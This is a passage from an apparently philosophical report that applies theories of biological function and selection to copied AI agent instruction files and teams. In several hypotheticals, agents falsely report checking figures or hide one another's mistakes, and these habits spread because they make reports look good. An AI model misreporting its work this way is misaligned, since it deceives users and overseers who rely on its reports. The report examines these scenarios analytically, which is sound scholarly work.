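The teams average 2.2 and 1.3 copies per agent, so the covariance between teams is 0.135. Within each team the covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × (−0.5), or −0.08. The sum is 0.055, and dividing by the overall average of 1.75 copies gives a rise of 0.031. Differences between the teams add 7.7 percentage points and differences within them subtract 4.6.

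The gain does not last if copies stay in their parents' team. Sharers rise to about 58% of all agents after three rounds, while the faster-growing team comes to dominate the population. But their share is falling inside that team too, and by the sixth round they make up less than half of all agents. If nothing else changes, they eventually disappear.

### When the group is only a sum of its members

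A team can also do well simply because its members do. The biologist George Williams distinguished group adaptations, which evolved because they benefited the group, from benefits that a group gets by accident. In his example, a herd of deer may be fast only because each deer is fast. Each deer is fast because fast deer leave more young, and the herd's speed has no function of its own.

The agents that check their figures could be like the deer. Suppose that a checker leaves two copies and any other agent leaves one, whatever team they are in, and that the two teams again contain 80 and 20 checkers. The first team averages 1.8 copies per agent and the second averages 1.2, so the covariance between checking and copies left is 0.09 between teams and 0.16 within each team. In Price's equation, differences between teams therefore account for 36% of the spread of checking, although an agent's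 team has no effect on how many copies it leaves.

Contextual analysis, a different statistical method, avoids this result. It estimates how much an individual's success depends on its own trait and how much on the make-up of its group once its own trait is taken into account. Checking adds one copy for the agent that does it, and the team's make-up adds nothing. Sharing reduces the agent's own copies by half a copy, and moving from a team with no sharers to a team full of sharers adds two copies.

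Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, pointed out that contextual analysis and Price's equation have different implications for what counts as group selection. They also give different amounts. For the sharers, contextual analysis attributes a gain of 10.3 percentage points to the team and a loss of 7.1 to the individual, while Price's equation gives 7.7 and 4.6. Earnshaw (2015), in *Group selection and contextual analysis*, argues that the Price method suits cases in which groups produce new groups, but not cases in which a group's success is just the success of its members. He also concludes that in some cases there is no determinate answer to how much of the total effect came from group selection.

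Shelton and Michod apply a third approach to cells that live in groups. They compare how well a cell does in its group with how well it would do alone, on the assumption that only group selection can make cells worse off when removed from the group. A solitary agent that spent time trying to share would leave fewer copies than one that did not, whereas checking would help an agent even if it worked alone. Sharing could therefore spread only because of what it does in teams, so it is a better candidate than checking for a trait with a function in the team's work.

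### When people copy the team itself

In the example, though, people copy individual agents rather than teams, and the copies happen to stay together. The mathematical biologists Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen set a stricter standard for treating a group as a unit with adaptations. They listed several links that should hold between selection and groups doing as well as possible. One is that no new variant will spread if every group is doing as well as it can.

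The two teams fail this test. A team's average output is 1 + 1.5x copies per agent, where x is the fraction of agents that share, so it is highest when everyone shares. But a single non-sharer among 99 sharers leaves 2.98 copies while each sharer leaves 2.48, so non-sharing spreads even in a team that started at its maximum average output.

Now suppose the firm instead copies whole teams, keeping the same mix of members each time. The team with 80 sharers produces an average of 2.2 new teams, and the other team produces 1.3. The share of sharers rises from 50% to 57.7%. This is the full gain from differences between the teams, because the share within each team stays constant. A team with one non-sharer now produces an average of 2.485 new teams, compared with 2.5 for a team in which everyone shares, so the non-sharing variant no longer spreads.

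Gardner and Grafen concluded that only clonal groups, whose members are genetically identical, and to a lesser extent groups that suppress competition among their members, count as adaptive units. Okasha and Paternotte point out that this conclusion depends on whether the "scope" for selection includes only the genetic variants actually present or every possible variant. The choice of definition affects whether clonal groups or groups without internal competition are the clearest cases of group adaptation. They also show that contextual analysis can formally define group adaptation, so the idea does not depend on Price's way of dividing up evolutionary change.

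Few animal groups meet conditions like these, but groups of software agents can meet them easily, since anyone can create a clonal team by starting 100 agents from one instruction file. In that case, attributing the function to the team hardly conflicts with attributing it to the lineage of files. A line telling the agents to share is in the file because earlier teams started from files with that line did well, much as a gene for cooperation among cells is in an egg because bodies grown from such eggs did well.

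Suppose that a firm finds that teams of one planner and four coders outperform teams of five coders, and keeps copying the mixed teams as sets. The division of labour is now common because it made earlier teams perform better. No single member has this trait, and neither the planner's file nor the coder's file would show it. If the trait has a function, the function belongs to the team.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, gives a general condition for a combination to become a unit of this kind. Evolution has produced new kinds of individual several times, for example when single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms. In each case, Rainey says, the combination became an evolutionary individual only when reproduction and heredity worked at its own level, so that whole combinations varied, left descendants and passed on their traits. The parts gave up much of their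 independence.

Rainey allows the combination to reproduce with outside help. Outside arrangements, which he calls scaffolds, can make the parts succeed or fail together. The firm's practice of copying whole teams would be a scaffold, and if the firm went back to copying the best individual agents, the teams would again be just the sums of their members.

He applies the condition to combinations of people and AI, and distinguishes three routes. In the first, AI systems that do not reproduce change the conditions under which people evolve. He puts today's large language models here and says they show "persistence without descent", since developers retrain and update them but the models leave no independent offspring. In the second, AI systems reproduce as lineages of their own and form partnerships with people. In the third, parents pass AI systems on to their children by some stable rule,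 so that people and AI form a joint line of descent. Only the second and third routes would create lineages of human–AI combinations.

Rainey's example of a business is closest to the teams. Businesses vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily reproduce. If a business put its routines, knowledge and training methods into portable AI systems, somebody could copy those systems to a new place, where they would recruit new people and produce a business much like the old one. Competition could then favour the businesses that left the most descendants. He expects such businesses would hire, train and keep people according to how well they followed the AI systems' routines.

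He admits that this analysis is speculative, and he does not discuss selected-effects functions. If his scenario came about, a hiring routine that screened out independent-minded staff might become common because businesses with it produced more faithful copies of themselves. The theory clearly implies that the routine's function would then be to keep the business's descendants like their parent. That function would belong to the business, and it might serve neither the staff nor any single agent.

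### Is the function good for its bearer?

Sharing shows that a trait can have a function without benefiting the individual that has it, since each sharer would leave more copies if it stopped sharing. This raises the question of whether selection gives anything an interest in what its traits do.

Environmental philosophers have argued about this for decades because they want to know whether trees and bacteria, which feel nothing, have interests. In *Will intelligent machines become moral patients?*, Moosavi (2023) uses an account from Frances Kamm to explain what an interest would have to be. People have reason to preserve the *Mona Lisa* as an end in itself, but not for the painting's sake, because preservation is not good for the painting. Rescuing a drowning person, however, is good for that person. Moosavi sees no reason to expect that people will owe future AI systems moral protection.

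The case for machine interests starts with plants. Basl and Sandler, in *The good of non-sentient entities*, argue in three steps:

1. The parts of a plant are there because selection favoured them for what they did.
2. A thing whose parts have this kind of history is directed toward ends.
3. Whatever helps such a thing to reach its ends is good for it.

Sunlight is good for a maple, and would be even if nobody cared about maples. But people also select the parts of clocks and wheelbarrows for what they do, so by the same reasoning wheelbarrows would have a good of their own. Basl and Sandler looked for a relevant difference between organisms and artifacts, found none they could defend, and accepted the conclusion.

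One proposed difference is that an artifact's goals come from its makers. Basl and Sandler reply that where a goal came from does not determine whose goal it is. Parents might shape a child, through genes and upbringing, to want to be a musician. Explaining the child's ambition requires mentioning the parents, but the ambition is the child's. On this reasoning, even a sentence that an engineer wrote deliberately could give an agent a good of its own. This report's distinction between derived functions and functions of one's own would then not matter for interests.

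It may seem absurd that so many entities have interests, and Moosavi reviews attempts to restrict the number in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*. Gary Varner required natural selection, which excludes wheelbarrows. But his rule also excludes organisms that biologists engineer in a laboratory, and it may include clay crystals, since natural selection may act on them too. Basl says in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology* that engineered organisms, which are both organisms and artifacts, force philosophers to reconsider the idea that only organisms have interests.

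Basl wrote that paper in reply to the philosopher Sune Holm, who thinks the organisational theory of function handles engineered organisms better. On this theory, a part has a function if it helps maintain a system that in turn maintains the part. The heart sends blood to the body, and the body keeps the heart alive. History is irrelevant, so an engineered bacterium has interests as soon as it lives and repairs itself, while a wheelbarrow has none. The theory also removes the conflict between what a part is for and what is good for the whole, because a part's function is its contribution to the whole.

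An ordinary running agent would probably not qualify under the organisational theory, because people keep its computer powered and its files intact. An agent that earned money and paid for its own servers would come closer. But critics say the theory is also too broad, because flames and hurricanes help to keep themselves going too. Garson adds the example of panic disorder, in which each attack makes the sufferer more watchful for the next. This watchfulness helps the disorder to last, but doctors do not conclude that it is working as it should.

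In a later definition that Moosavi quotes, Basl says that an organism has something as an end only if there was selection for it at the level of individual organisms. He added this condition so that the ends of an organism's parts would not automatically count as the organism's. If the condition is extended to software, who has the interest depends on the level at which selection took place. If selection for sharing took place among whole teams, sharing is good for the team but not necessarily for the agent that shares. If the offer to save files spread because files containing it did better, the lineage of files might have an interest in the offer, but the running agent would not.

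Moosavi objects to both halves of this reasoning. First, a thing can have a purpose without benefiting from it. Eyes are for seeing, but it is the person who benefits from the seeing. An exercise routine has the purpose of making someone fitter, and nobody supposes that the routine is better off. Second, a causal history doesn't show that anything is good for anyone. Mark Bedau described a stick that floats down a river, hits a rock and stays pinned there by the backwash it creates. The stick stays there because it creates the backwash, but being pinned doesn't benefit the stick.

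Her objection is hard to answer for the lineage of files. Selection explains why so many files contain the offer. But this is good for the lineage only if having more copies is better for a lineage, and the history of selection doesn't show that. Basl's position is more modest than it sounds, because he thinks that interests of this kind generally carry no moral weight. He imagines the last woman on Earth destroying her remaining artifacts before she dies, and holds that she does nothing wrong. Moosavi replies that his example would work equally well if the artifacts had no interests at all.

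Moosavi prefers a theory on which calling something a function presupposes that somebody benefits. A car makes noise and carries people, but only carrying people is its function, because that is what people find useful. A lion's heart benefits the lion, and would do so even if there were no people. On this theory, an offer that spreads purely through automatic copying, without benefiting any user, would have no function, only an effect that explains why it is common. Many philosophers of biology reject the theory because it builds value into biology, and Moosavi acknowledges that the question is open. Anyone who accepts the theory should reject the claim that uncontrolled selection alone gives the offer a function.

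### What has a stake in what an agent does?

In his essay on what AI wants, Boudry relies on a less demanding idea of interests, the feedback loop between what a gene does and how common it becomes. A moth whose wings mislead predators doesn't understand the trick, and neither do its genes, but the genes have a stake in whether it works. He says that a deployed language model has no such stake because its success at deceiving people does not affect its own propagation, so its apparent deception does not serve selfish goals.

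He supports this with Eric Drexler's observation that many AI products are now loose collections of models. A product may start dozens of models on demand, each for a brief task, with no lasting entity uniting them. If nothing persists, it is hard to say whose survival could be at stake.

Boudry is mostly right about the running agent. A run that misleads a user into saving its file still ends on schedule, while the file persists. The exceptions are agents that copy their own running state to another computer, and long-running agents that a firm keeps or stops depending on what they do, such as the stock-watchers with weekly reports.

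He is also largely right about a model's weights. If people stop using a model, the company runs fewer copies and may retire it sooner, so its spread depends somewhat on its behaviour. But there are few models, and they do not compete to produce their successors, so there is little selection among them.

Boudry's claim is false of the lineage of files wherever people or programs copy files because of what the agents do. Suppose one file tells its agents to end every report by saying they have checked the figures, whether or not they have. If users trust such reports and copy that file more often, the false statement helps the file spread. This fits Boudry's description of deception in biology as the strategic transmission of false information that benefits the deceiver's own survival or reproduction. The file benefits as the moth's genes do, while the running agent gains nothing.

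Boudry might answer, as he says elsewhere in the essay, that an interest requires a cohesive agent whose survival is at stake. But that would count against his own example, since a gene is no more an agent than a text file is. Nor does the stake require the gene or file to produce something lasting and unified. A firm can start dozens of short-lived agents from the same file and then copy the file, just as short-lived moths can pass on a gene.

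His claim would also be false of a team that a firm copies or drops as a whole. If managers duplicate the teams with the best reported results, a habit among the agents of hiding one another's mistakes could spread because it makes the team look good, even if it wouldn't help any member's file on its own. If managers instead break up the teams after each project and copy the agents with the best individual records, the habit cannot affect whether the team is copied. Selection then acts on the separate files, and a file whose agents expose their colleagues' mistakes might do better than one whose agents hide them.

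## Can past selection say how an agent ought to work now?

Managers who copy the teams with the best reported results may end up giving agents the function of hiding one another's mistakes. Nobody could find this function by inspecting the agents, because it depends on which earlier teams the managers copied and why. Critics of selected-effects theory doubt that such past events can set a standard for an agent running today. Some point to things that work well without any history of selection, and others argue that history makes no difference to how anything works now.

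### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell it from the original. Davidson argued that Swampman cannot recognise Davidson's friends, because it has never met them, and that the sounds it makes mean nothing.

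Millikan had described a similar double in her 1984 book. In *On Swampkinds*, she explains that Davidson was concerned with Swampman's lack of a personal past, while she was concerned with his lack of an evolutionary past. On her definition, the organ in Swampman's chest does not have the function of pumping blood, because it is not a copy of anything and nothing with a function produced it. If it began to leak, a doctor would want to say that it had gone wrong, but there is nothing it was supposed to do. She writes that if Swampman's brain would make good soup for cannibals, that is as much its function as thinking.

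Many philosophers think it obvious that exact duplicates must have the same functions. Millikan compares the case to fool's gold, which people can mistake for gold even if they know what "gold" means. Her definition is meant to describe what purposes are in the actual world, where nothing as intricate as a human body has ever appeared without a history of selection. Intricate structure is therefore a reliable sign of function, as red litmus paper is a reliable sign of acid. But a neutral liquid that somehow turned the paper red would still not be an acid.

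The two sides might just be using "function" differently. Millikan illustrates this worry with William James's story about campers who argued over whether a man had gone round a squirrel. The man had circled the tree the squirrel was on, but the squirrel had kept to the far side of the trunk, always facing him, so each side was right in one sense of "gone round".

She answers that the question is not only about a word, because sciences need what she calls real kinds, groups whose members are alike for a reason, so that studying a few teaches us about most of them. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs' genes are copied from a common stock and selection keeps removing harmful variants. No such process connects Swampman with people in general. Someone who studied Swampman could learn a lot about Davidson, including that he spoke French with an accent, but only because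 the two are physically identical.

Neander reached a similar conclusion in "Swampcow". According to Millikan, Neander held that philosophers should not change biologists' definition of a species, and that definition excludes Swampman because he has no human ancestors. Millikan agrees about the definition but thinks anyone who relies on it must still explain why it matters.

### New traits and duplicate agents

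The problem also arises, in a milder form, for real organisms. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, describe a bacterium with a new mutation that lets it digest a new type of sugar. The mutation helps the bacterium at once, but on selected-effects theory it has no function until selection has favoured it. Garson accepts this and holds that nothing in biology has a function until it has been through a few rounds of selection. A defender can say that the first mutation was useful by luck. Usefulness alone doesn't make something a function. Heart sounds help doctors, for example, but making them isn't a function of the heart.

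An agent that somebody edited today is usually in a better position than the bacterium. If an engineer adds "Check every total twice" to an agent's instruction file this morning, the line immediately has the derived function of preventing mistakes, because she wrote it for that. Only a line that arrived by accident would need selection to give it a function.

A new line also has old parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives a parallel case, the desire to dance around a magnolia tree while wearing two carrots for horns, which probably nobody has ever had. If a desire got its content only from past selection of that same desire, this one would have no content the first time somebody had it. Theorists can avoid this result by holding that the concepts in the desire have their own histories and that the desire gets its content by combining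 them.

Words also have histories, and Millikan counts them among the things with proper functions. The words in a new instruction can therefore determine what an agent is supposed to do, even though nobody has copied the sentence before, but they don't determine why the sentence is there. "Offer to save this file" is an instruction to make an offer whether someone wrote it to help users or pasted it in by mistake.

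A human being formed by accident is so improbable that most people can ignore the possibility, but duplicate instructions are common. Suppose that "Offer to save this file" has spread in one firm because it got the files containing it saved, and an engineer at another firm, who has never seen those files, types the same sentence. If everything else about the two agents matches, no test of their behaviour could tell them apart. At the first firm, the sentence has the direct function of getting its file saved, but at the second it has only the function the engineer gave it, which might be to let users keep a record of how the agent works.

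It could be hard to establish whether the second sentence is new. On Millikan's test, it is a copy if it would have differed had the original differed. An engineer might ask a language model to write the file, and the model might have learned the sentence from the first firm's files during training. The second sentence could then have ancestors she doesn't know about.

A duplicate that nobody meant to write would be closer to Swampman. Suppose a disk fault happened to turn some other sentence into this one. The agent would make the offer and users would save its file, but on Millikan's theory the first offer would have no function.

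Millikan's argument about kinds is less persuasive for software than for animals. People often copy agents exactly, so what an engineer learns about one agent will apply to any other with the same files, weights and tools, whatever its origin. Millikan can accept this, since she puts Davidson and Swampman in a real kind of their own based on their shared inner constitution. But knowing that two agents belong to such a kind only helps to predict what they will do, and gives no standard that both could fail to meet.

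Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, give history a similar role in explaining what an AI system's outputs mean. They imagine a program called SmartCredit that gives a bank customer a score of 550. Its designers trained it to match the scores human assessors gave in millions of old cases. With different training data, the same initial program could have learned to evaluate political affiliation instead. Cappelen and Dever therefore look to the program's causal history, as well as its calculations, to explain why 550 is a judgement about credit. On this approach, identical weights that arose by accident might produce the same number, but it would not mean anything about credit.

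### Does history do any work now?

The two firms' agents make the same offer because they now have the same words, model and tools. Some critics conclude that past selection makes no difference. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, attribute this charge to Christensen and Bickhard and to Moreno and Mossio, who object that selected-effects functions bear no relation to what a trait now contributes to the system.

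Mossio, Saborido and Moreno instead defend the organisational account, on which a living thing and its parts maintain each other. They call this mutual dependence organisational closure, and stress that a living thing would fall apart without a constant supply of energy and matter. On this account, a heart that cannot pump malfunctions because it no longer helps maintain the body that maintains it. The standard comes from how the organism works now, so Swampman's heart has a function from its first beat.

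Selected-effects theorists can answer that they set out to explain why hearts are there, not how hearts work. The same distinction applies to the offer. An individual agent makes the offer because its program gives the instruction file to the model and the model follows the sentence. The offer is common among agents because earlier offers got files saved. Only the second explanation would change if the sentence had arrived by accident.

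Neander makes the stronger claim that selected functions can play a significant part in explaining how complex systems operate, though she admits that they lack the relevant causal power. She distinguishes a minimal notion of function, roughly what a part does, from normal or proper function. Selected functions might help explain a system, for example by identifying the normal case. A physiologist who writes that the heart pumps blood is describing healthy hearts, and needs some reason to treat leaking ones as exceptions.

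An engineer can use an agent's history to decide what to look for, although the critics are right that she does not need it to predict the agent's next response. If a file spread because its agents' reports looked careful, she has reason to check whether the agents do the work that the reports describe. Reading a few reports would not give her that reason, because they would all look careful.

### Selection as a sieve

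Besides objecting that history is idle, García-Valdecasas and Deacon argue that selection cannot create functions because it presupposes them. They regard natural selection as a passive filter that does no physical work. Organisms do all the work of staying alive and reproducing, and they must produce more variants than will survive for selection to have anything to act on. On this view, a heart must already be doing something beneficial before selection can preserve it.

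Some critics think that selected-effects theory leads to a vicious regress. The theorist explains the function of today's hearts by the success of earlier hearts, and the function of those by the success of still earlier ones. The explanation never reaches the work that made any heart successful.

But Millikan's definition requires only that certain ancestors did F, not that F was already their function, so the regress can end with an effect that was not a function. If somebody pastes in an offer by accident and programs copy a file because of it, that first offer has an effect but no function, and later offers have a function because of that effect. García-Valdecasas and Deacon would still say that a beneficial effect is a function from the start and that selection only confirms it. The remaining dispute is whether benefit is enough, since selected-effects theorists agree that somebody or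 something has to do the work.

They also argue that some versions of the theory cannot distinguish the heart's pumping from its red colour, because parents pass on both. They acknowledge that this objection applies only to versions on which any inherited effect counts as a function. Millikan's explanation clause excludes the colour for the same reason it excludes the thumping.

The comparison with a sieve fits AI agents less well than it fits organisms. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, complained to him in 1866 that the term wrongly suggested that nature chooses. Users of AI agents do choose, and people pay for the computers that run the agents and copy their files, so the work behind the selection comes mostly from outside the agents.

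García-Valdecasas and Deacon define function by the work an organism does, moment by moment, to counter its tendency to break down. A mammal's metabolism, for example, replaces the heat its body loses. They compare this to an object's velocity at an instant, which a physicist can assign without waiting to see where the object ends up. An ordinary AI agent does no such work, so on their account its traits would have no functions of this kind, however many times it had been copied. The organisational account excludes ordinary agents for a similar reason.

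### Can a broken copy malfunction?

Paul Sheldon Davies denies that selected-effects theory has the advantage it seemed to have in explaining how a thing can have a function it cannot perform. He argues that selection favoured hearts that could pump, so the selected type includes only hearts with that ability. A heart that cannot pump is not of that type, so it does not have the type's function and cannot malfunction. Bourgeois (2014), in *Purpose and Design in Organisms and Artifacts*, groups Davies with Cummins because both define a part's function by what it contributes to the system.

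Selected-effects theorists reply that membership in a category depends on descent, not ability. Millikan points out that defective things cannot get into their categories by resembling working ones. Driftwood is not an oar, however closely it resembles one. Conversely, a device built on an entirely new principle can be a can opener even if it has never opened a can. Being defective also differs from being a borderline case. A monograph, she says, may be only marginally a book without being a defective one.

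In her example, a child who pronounces "sin" like "thin" has said "sin" badly, rather than "thin" correctly, because the utterance descends from earlier uses of "sin". An instruction can be miscopied in the same way. Suppose somebody retyping a file turns "Do not delete the backups" into "Do now delete the backups". The new sentence is clear, and an agent can follow it perfectly. It is defective only as a copy of the old one, whose ancestors spread because they protected backups. Davies's argument would put the new sentence outside the selected type, and it would then be hard to say what had gone wrong without citing what the typist meant to write.

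Descent is not always enough to identify a fault in software, because people also change instructions on purpose. If an administrator rewrites "Offer to save this file" as "Never offer to save this file", the new sentence keeps most of the old words, but it is not a bad copy because it does what she wanted. To tell whether an edited file is faulty, one has to know whether the editor was trying to preserve the old instruction or replace it. Biologists do not face this question, because mutations in organisms have no authors.

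A trait can also lose an ability without malfunctioning. Some cavefish have eyes that no longer see, and García-Valdecasas and Deacon object that selected-effects theorists may have to say those eyes still have the function of seeing. Theorists who require recent selection or recent usefulness avoid this problem, because on their view the eyes lost that function long ago.

Critics of selected-effects theory now have their own explanation of malfunction. Dong and Piccinini describe a proposal by Brandon Conley, who defends an account of function like Cummins's. Conley proposes that an item malfunctions when it fails to play the role that similar items play in similar systems. A diseased heart malfunctions because it fails to pump as other hearts do, and this explanation doesn't depend on why hearts exist.

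This proposal depends on which items one compares. Millikan raised a related problem for explaining what is normal for mice by the average conditions in which they live. If somebody threw every mouse but one into outer space, the average conditions for mice would become those of outer space. Mass failures are far-fetched for mice, but one faulty software update can reach every copy of an agent overnight. If all the agents then failed in the same way, comparing them with each other would reveal no malfunction. Conley could compare them with last week's agents instead, but he would need a reason to use those as the standard.

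### Contributing to a goal

Dong and Piccinini favour a goal-contribution account, on which a trait's function is the regular contribution that traits of its type make to an organism's goals. They list survival, development, reproduction and helping others as goals. The bacterium's new ability to digest sugar has a function at once because it helps the bacterium survive. They require regularity to exclude lucky accidents. If a headache sends someone to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office, it saves their life, but saving people from bombs is not a function of headaches.

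The word "regular" is awkward for a new trait, because the first bacterium with the mutation has no record of regular contributions. The account must therefore refer to what the trait would regularly do under suitable conditions. Millikan argues that theorists who rely on what things would do have trouble specifying those conditions without history. Her desk lamp gives light when she presses the switch, but not if it is under water or unplugged. A mouse flees from cats, but not if it has no oxygen. She thinks the relevant conditions for the mouse must have something to do with those in which fleeing helped earlier mice survive.

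This is less of a problem for tools, because their makers can specify the conditions. Dong and Piccinini say that selected-effects theory has trouble accounting for a newly invented gadget, which no process has yet selected. Their objection applies to versions restricted to natural selection, but not to Millikan's, because hers allows derived functions.

In *Teleology*, Tugby defends the goal-contribution approach as a general theory. He says plants and thermostats are arguably goal-directed systems too, and that the function of a thermostat's metal strip is to gauge temperature. He thinks supporters of the approach can still accept that selection explains why many things with functions exist. But Bourgeois argues that goal-contribution theorists need a better account of which systems have goals, and of how a thing can have a function it is not performing.

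For AI agents, the main difficulty is deciding whose goals count. If users want to keep good agents, the offer to save a file helps them do that, so it has a function. If two programs save and restart files and no one cares whether they do, the offer may spread just as fast without contributing to anyone's goal. To claim that the offer still has a function, one would have to show that the agent, or the line of files, has goals of its own. Butlin's argument that reinforcement learning can give a system goals might help, but saving the file would also have to contribute to one of those goals.

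### One offer that stops working

Suppose that 90% of a firm's office agents carry the sentence "Offer to save this file", which spread because users accepted the offers. The firm then updates the program that runs the agents and changes the name of the tool that saves files. The sentence stays the same, the agents still make the offer, and users still accept it, but saving fails because the agents use the tool's old name.

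| Account | Does the offer have a function that it now fails to perform? | Whose standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan's direct proper function | Yes, to get its file saved | The lineage of files |
| Godfrey-Smith's modern history | Yes, until the selection for it is no longer recent | The lineage's recent past |
| Millikan's derived function | Yes, if an author wrote the sentence so that users could save files | The author's |
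| Cummins's original account | No, because the offer can no longer lead to a saved file | Nobody's |
| The organisational account | No, because the offer never helped to sustain the running agent | Nobody's |
| García-Valdecasas and Deacon's account | No, because the agent does no work to maintain itself | Nobody's |
| Goal contribution | Yes, if saving files regularly served people's goals | The users' |

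Even on Millikan's theory, the sentence itself is not defective, because it is an accurate copy. It fails because conditions differ from those in which earlier copies got files saved, just as healthy lungs fail in a room without oxygen. If the update had instead cut the sentence to "Offer to save this", and the agents no longer knew what to save, the sentence itself would be defective. An engineer looking for the fault would want to distinguish these cases, since restoring the tool's name would fix only the first.

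The answers can also change over time. While the saving fails, the offers bring no extra copies. If the useless offers annoy people, so that carriers leave 0.9 copies for every copy a non-carrier leaves, the carriers' share will fall from 90% to below half in the 21st round. Because selection now works against the offer, on Godfrey-Smith's view it will eventually have no function, and the remaining offers will be vestigial, like the eyes of cavefish. On Millikan's original definition, which has no time limit, the offers will still have their function but fail to perform it.

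An identical agent at the second firm, where an engineer wrote the sentence herself, would fail in the same way after the same update. It would have no lineage to set a standard, but the engineer could still complain that it did not do what she wrote it to do. At the first firm, an administrator who had disliked the offers might be pleased that they had stopped working. She could agree that they were failing to perform their function and still see no reason to repair them. The sentence's function is the effect that made it common, and whether anyone ought to restore that effect depends on what the people at the firm want from their agents.

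## Are human purposes derived from evolution, as Dennett says?

So far, explanations of what an agent is for have often stopped at what somebody wanted. For example, an engineer's sentence has a derived function because she wanted something from it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett denied that human wants are a natural place to stop. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", chapter 8 of *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argued that natural selection designed people much as engineers design machines, so human purposes are derived in the same way as a machine's and are no more intrinsic.

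### Borrowed meaning

Dennett's argument is about intentionality, which in philosophy means being about something, not being deliberate. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) gives the example of a belief, which can be about an iceberg, although the iceberg itself isn't about anything. Purposes have intentionality too, because wanting a diamond is a state that is about diamonds, even if no such diamond exists.

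Sentences and maps are also about things, but they seem to get their aboutness from people. The ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon because people use such marks to communicate their beliefs about him. Philosophers call this kind of aboutness derived intentionality. Many of them think that thoughts have original intentionality, meaning aboutness that does not come from anything else.

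Machines, like sentences, seem to get their meaning from people. If someone loads an encyclopedia into a computer that answers questions, the answers mean something only because people built the system to inform them, though a naive user might think there was a mind at the other end. A chess program has the goal of winning, and some of its states are about the positions on the board, but it is still a tool or a toy.

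John Searle used this contrast to argue that computers cannot think. He imagined sitting in a room and following rules for manipulating Chinese characters so well that people outside took him for a Chinese speaker. The characters would mean something only to the people outside. Jerry Fodor disagreed with Searle about much else, but in 1985 he told Dennett that Searle was right about artifacts. Dennett had asked him about a vending machine that accepts a fake coin, and Fodor called the case irrelevant because the machine's intentionality is only derived. Dennett decided that this was his main disagreement with a large group of philosophers that also included Fred Dretske.

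### The robot and the sleeper

Dennett's reply begins with someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century. She must hibernate in a capsule until 2401, and she cannot rely on her descendants to look after her. A fixed installation with its own water and sunlight might work, but it could not move if somebody decided to build a road through it. So she builds a robot to carry the capsule. Dennett compares the fixed installation to a plant and the robot to an animal.

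The owner cannot steer the robot while she is asleep. It has to find energy, notice danger and make its own plans as conditions change. Other people may have had the same idea, so it may have to compete with their robots for fuel and fresh water, and judge when an alliance is worth the risk. For this, it almost certainly has to monitor its own states and be able to report on them. Its main goal is to preserve her, but it works out further goals from that one, and some may lead to projects that last a century. Another robot might even persuade it to put a different cause ahead of preserving her.

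Dennett reads Searle and Fodor as saying that this robot has no purposes except those it borrows from its owner, and that it only behaves as if it were deciding and planning. He answered that anyone who believes this must believe the same about people. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins had described organisms as survival machines for genes. Genes, like the sleeper, cannot respond quickly to what is going on around them, but the bodies that carry them can. People can ignore their genes' interests and choose goals of their own, but they exist only because their ancestors' bodies preserved those genes.

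The argument has three steps:

1. If an artifact exists to serve something else's ends, its purposes are only derived, however sophisticated it is.
2. People stand in that relation to their genes.
3. Therefore, people's purposes are only derived.

Dennett took the first step, that the robot's purposes are derived, from his opponents, so he did not have to believe it himself. They can escape the conclusion by rejecting that step and allowing that a sophisticated enough robot has purposes as original as anyone's. But they would then concede much of what Dennett wanted to show, which is that the robot and the person should be judged the same way. To resist him, they have to attack the second step, which gives genes the role the sleeper had.

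### Reasons that nobody had

Dennett himself raised the objection that genes do not want anything, and that biologists who call them selfish are using a metaphor. If human purposes come from the purposes of genes, then literal purposes depend on metaphorical ones. The robot also had an engineer who planned ahead, whereas human beings had none.

Dennett answered that the long process of natural selection does the designing, and genes only benefit from it. This process is sensitive to reasons, although nothing in it represents a reason. Hearts spread because they moved blood, not because of their rhythm, even though no one compared the two.

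Some enzymes remove wrong amino acids while a cell is building its proteins. An enzyme has no conception of an error, and what it does has a purely chemical explanation. But cells have such enzymes because the things they removed were errors. Similarly, a newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. The other chicks would compete for the foster parents' attention, which is a good reason to remove the eggs, but the cuckoo hasn't thought of it. Dennett called such reasons free-floating. He added that selection looks clever because it has probably tried the stupid designs too, and those didn't survive.

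In Dennett's view, a map gets its meaning from the mapmaker, and the mapmaker's thoughts get theirs from natural selection, where the chain ends. He said that if any intentionality deserves to be called original, it is that of natural selection. People are a late product of selection and can represent reasons, which gives them a foresight that selection lacks. But he thought a shopping list in someone's head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper, because what either list means depends on its role in a larger scheme of purposes.

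The title of Dennett's *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (2009) comes from a critic who wrote in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, one can make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thought this was exactly right, and that it was how Darwin had brought meaning and purpose into the physical world.

### Does natural selection need a mind?

Fodor objected that a process without a mind cannot select for one trait rather than another. In *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, published in the London Review of Books, he contrasted natural selection with a breeder, who can say which traits she was breeding for. But breeders do not always know what they are selecting for. An engineer who copies whichever instruction files testers reuse may be selecting for a sentence she has never read. The sentence was selected for if it caused the copying, and the same kind of causal fact exists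 in nature.

The philosopher Jon Ringen made a similar point against Dennett in a 1993 exchange in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. He accepted that there is selection for traits, but thought biologists could explain what this means without talking about what Mother Nature had in mind. Dennett replied in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993) that biologists have practical difficulty distinguishing real cases of selection for a trait, and overcome it with the same interpretive language that people use about one another. He also denied that engineers differ from natural selection in kind. Engineers range from those who adopt the first design that occurs to them to those who have brilliant insights, and he saw no point in this range where real purpose begins.

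Ringen's argument is stronger. The practical difficulties biologists face in finding out what selection favoured don't show that selection itself involves anything like a purpose. In the example of the greeting and the offer, deleting each line in turn showed which one caused the copying, without treating the population as if it had a mind.

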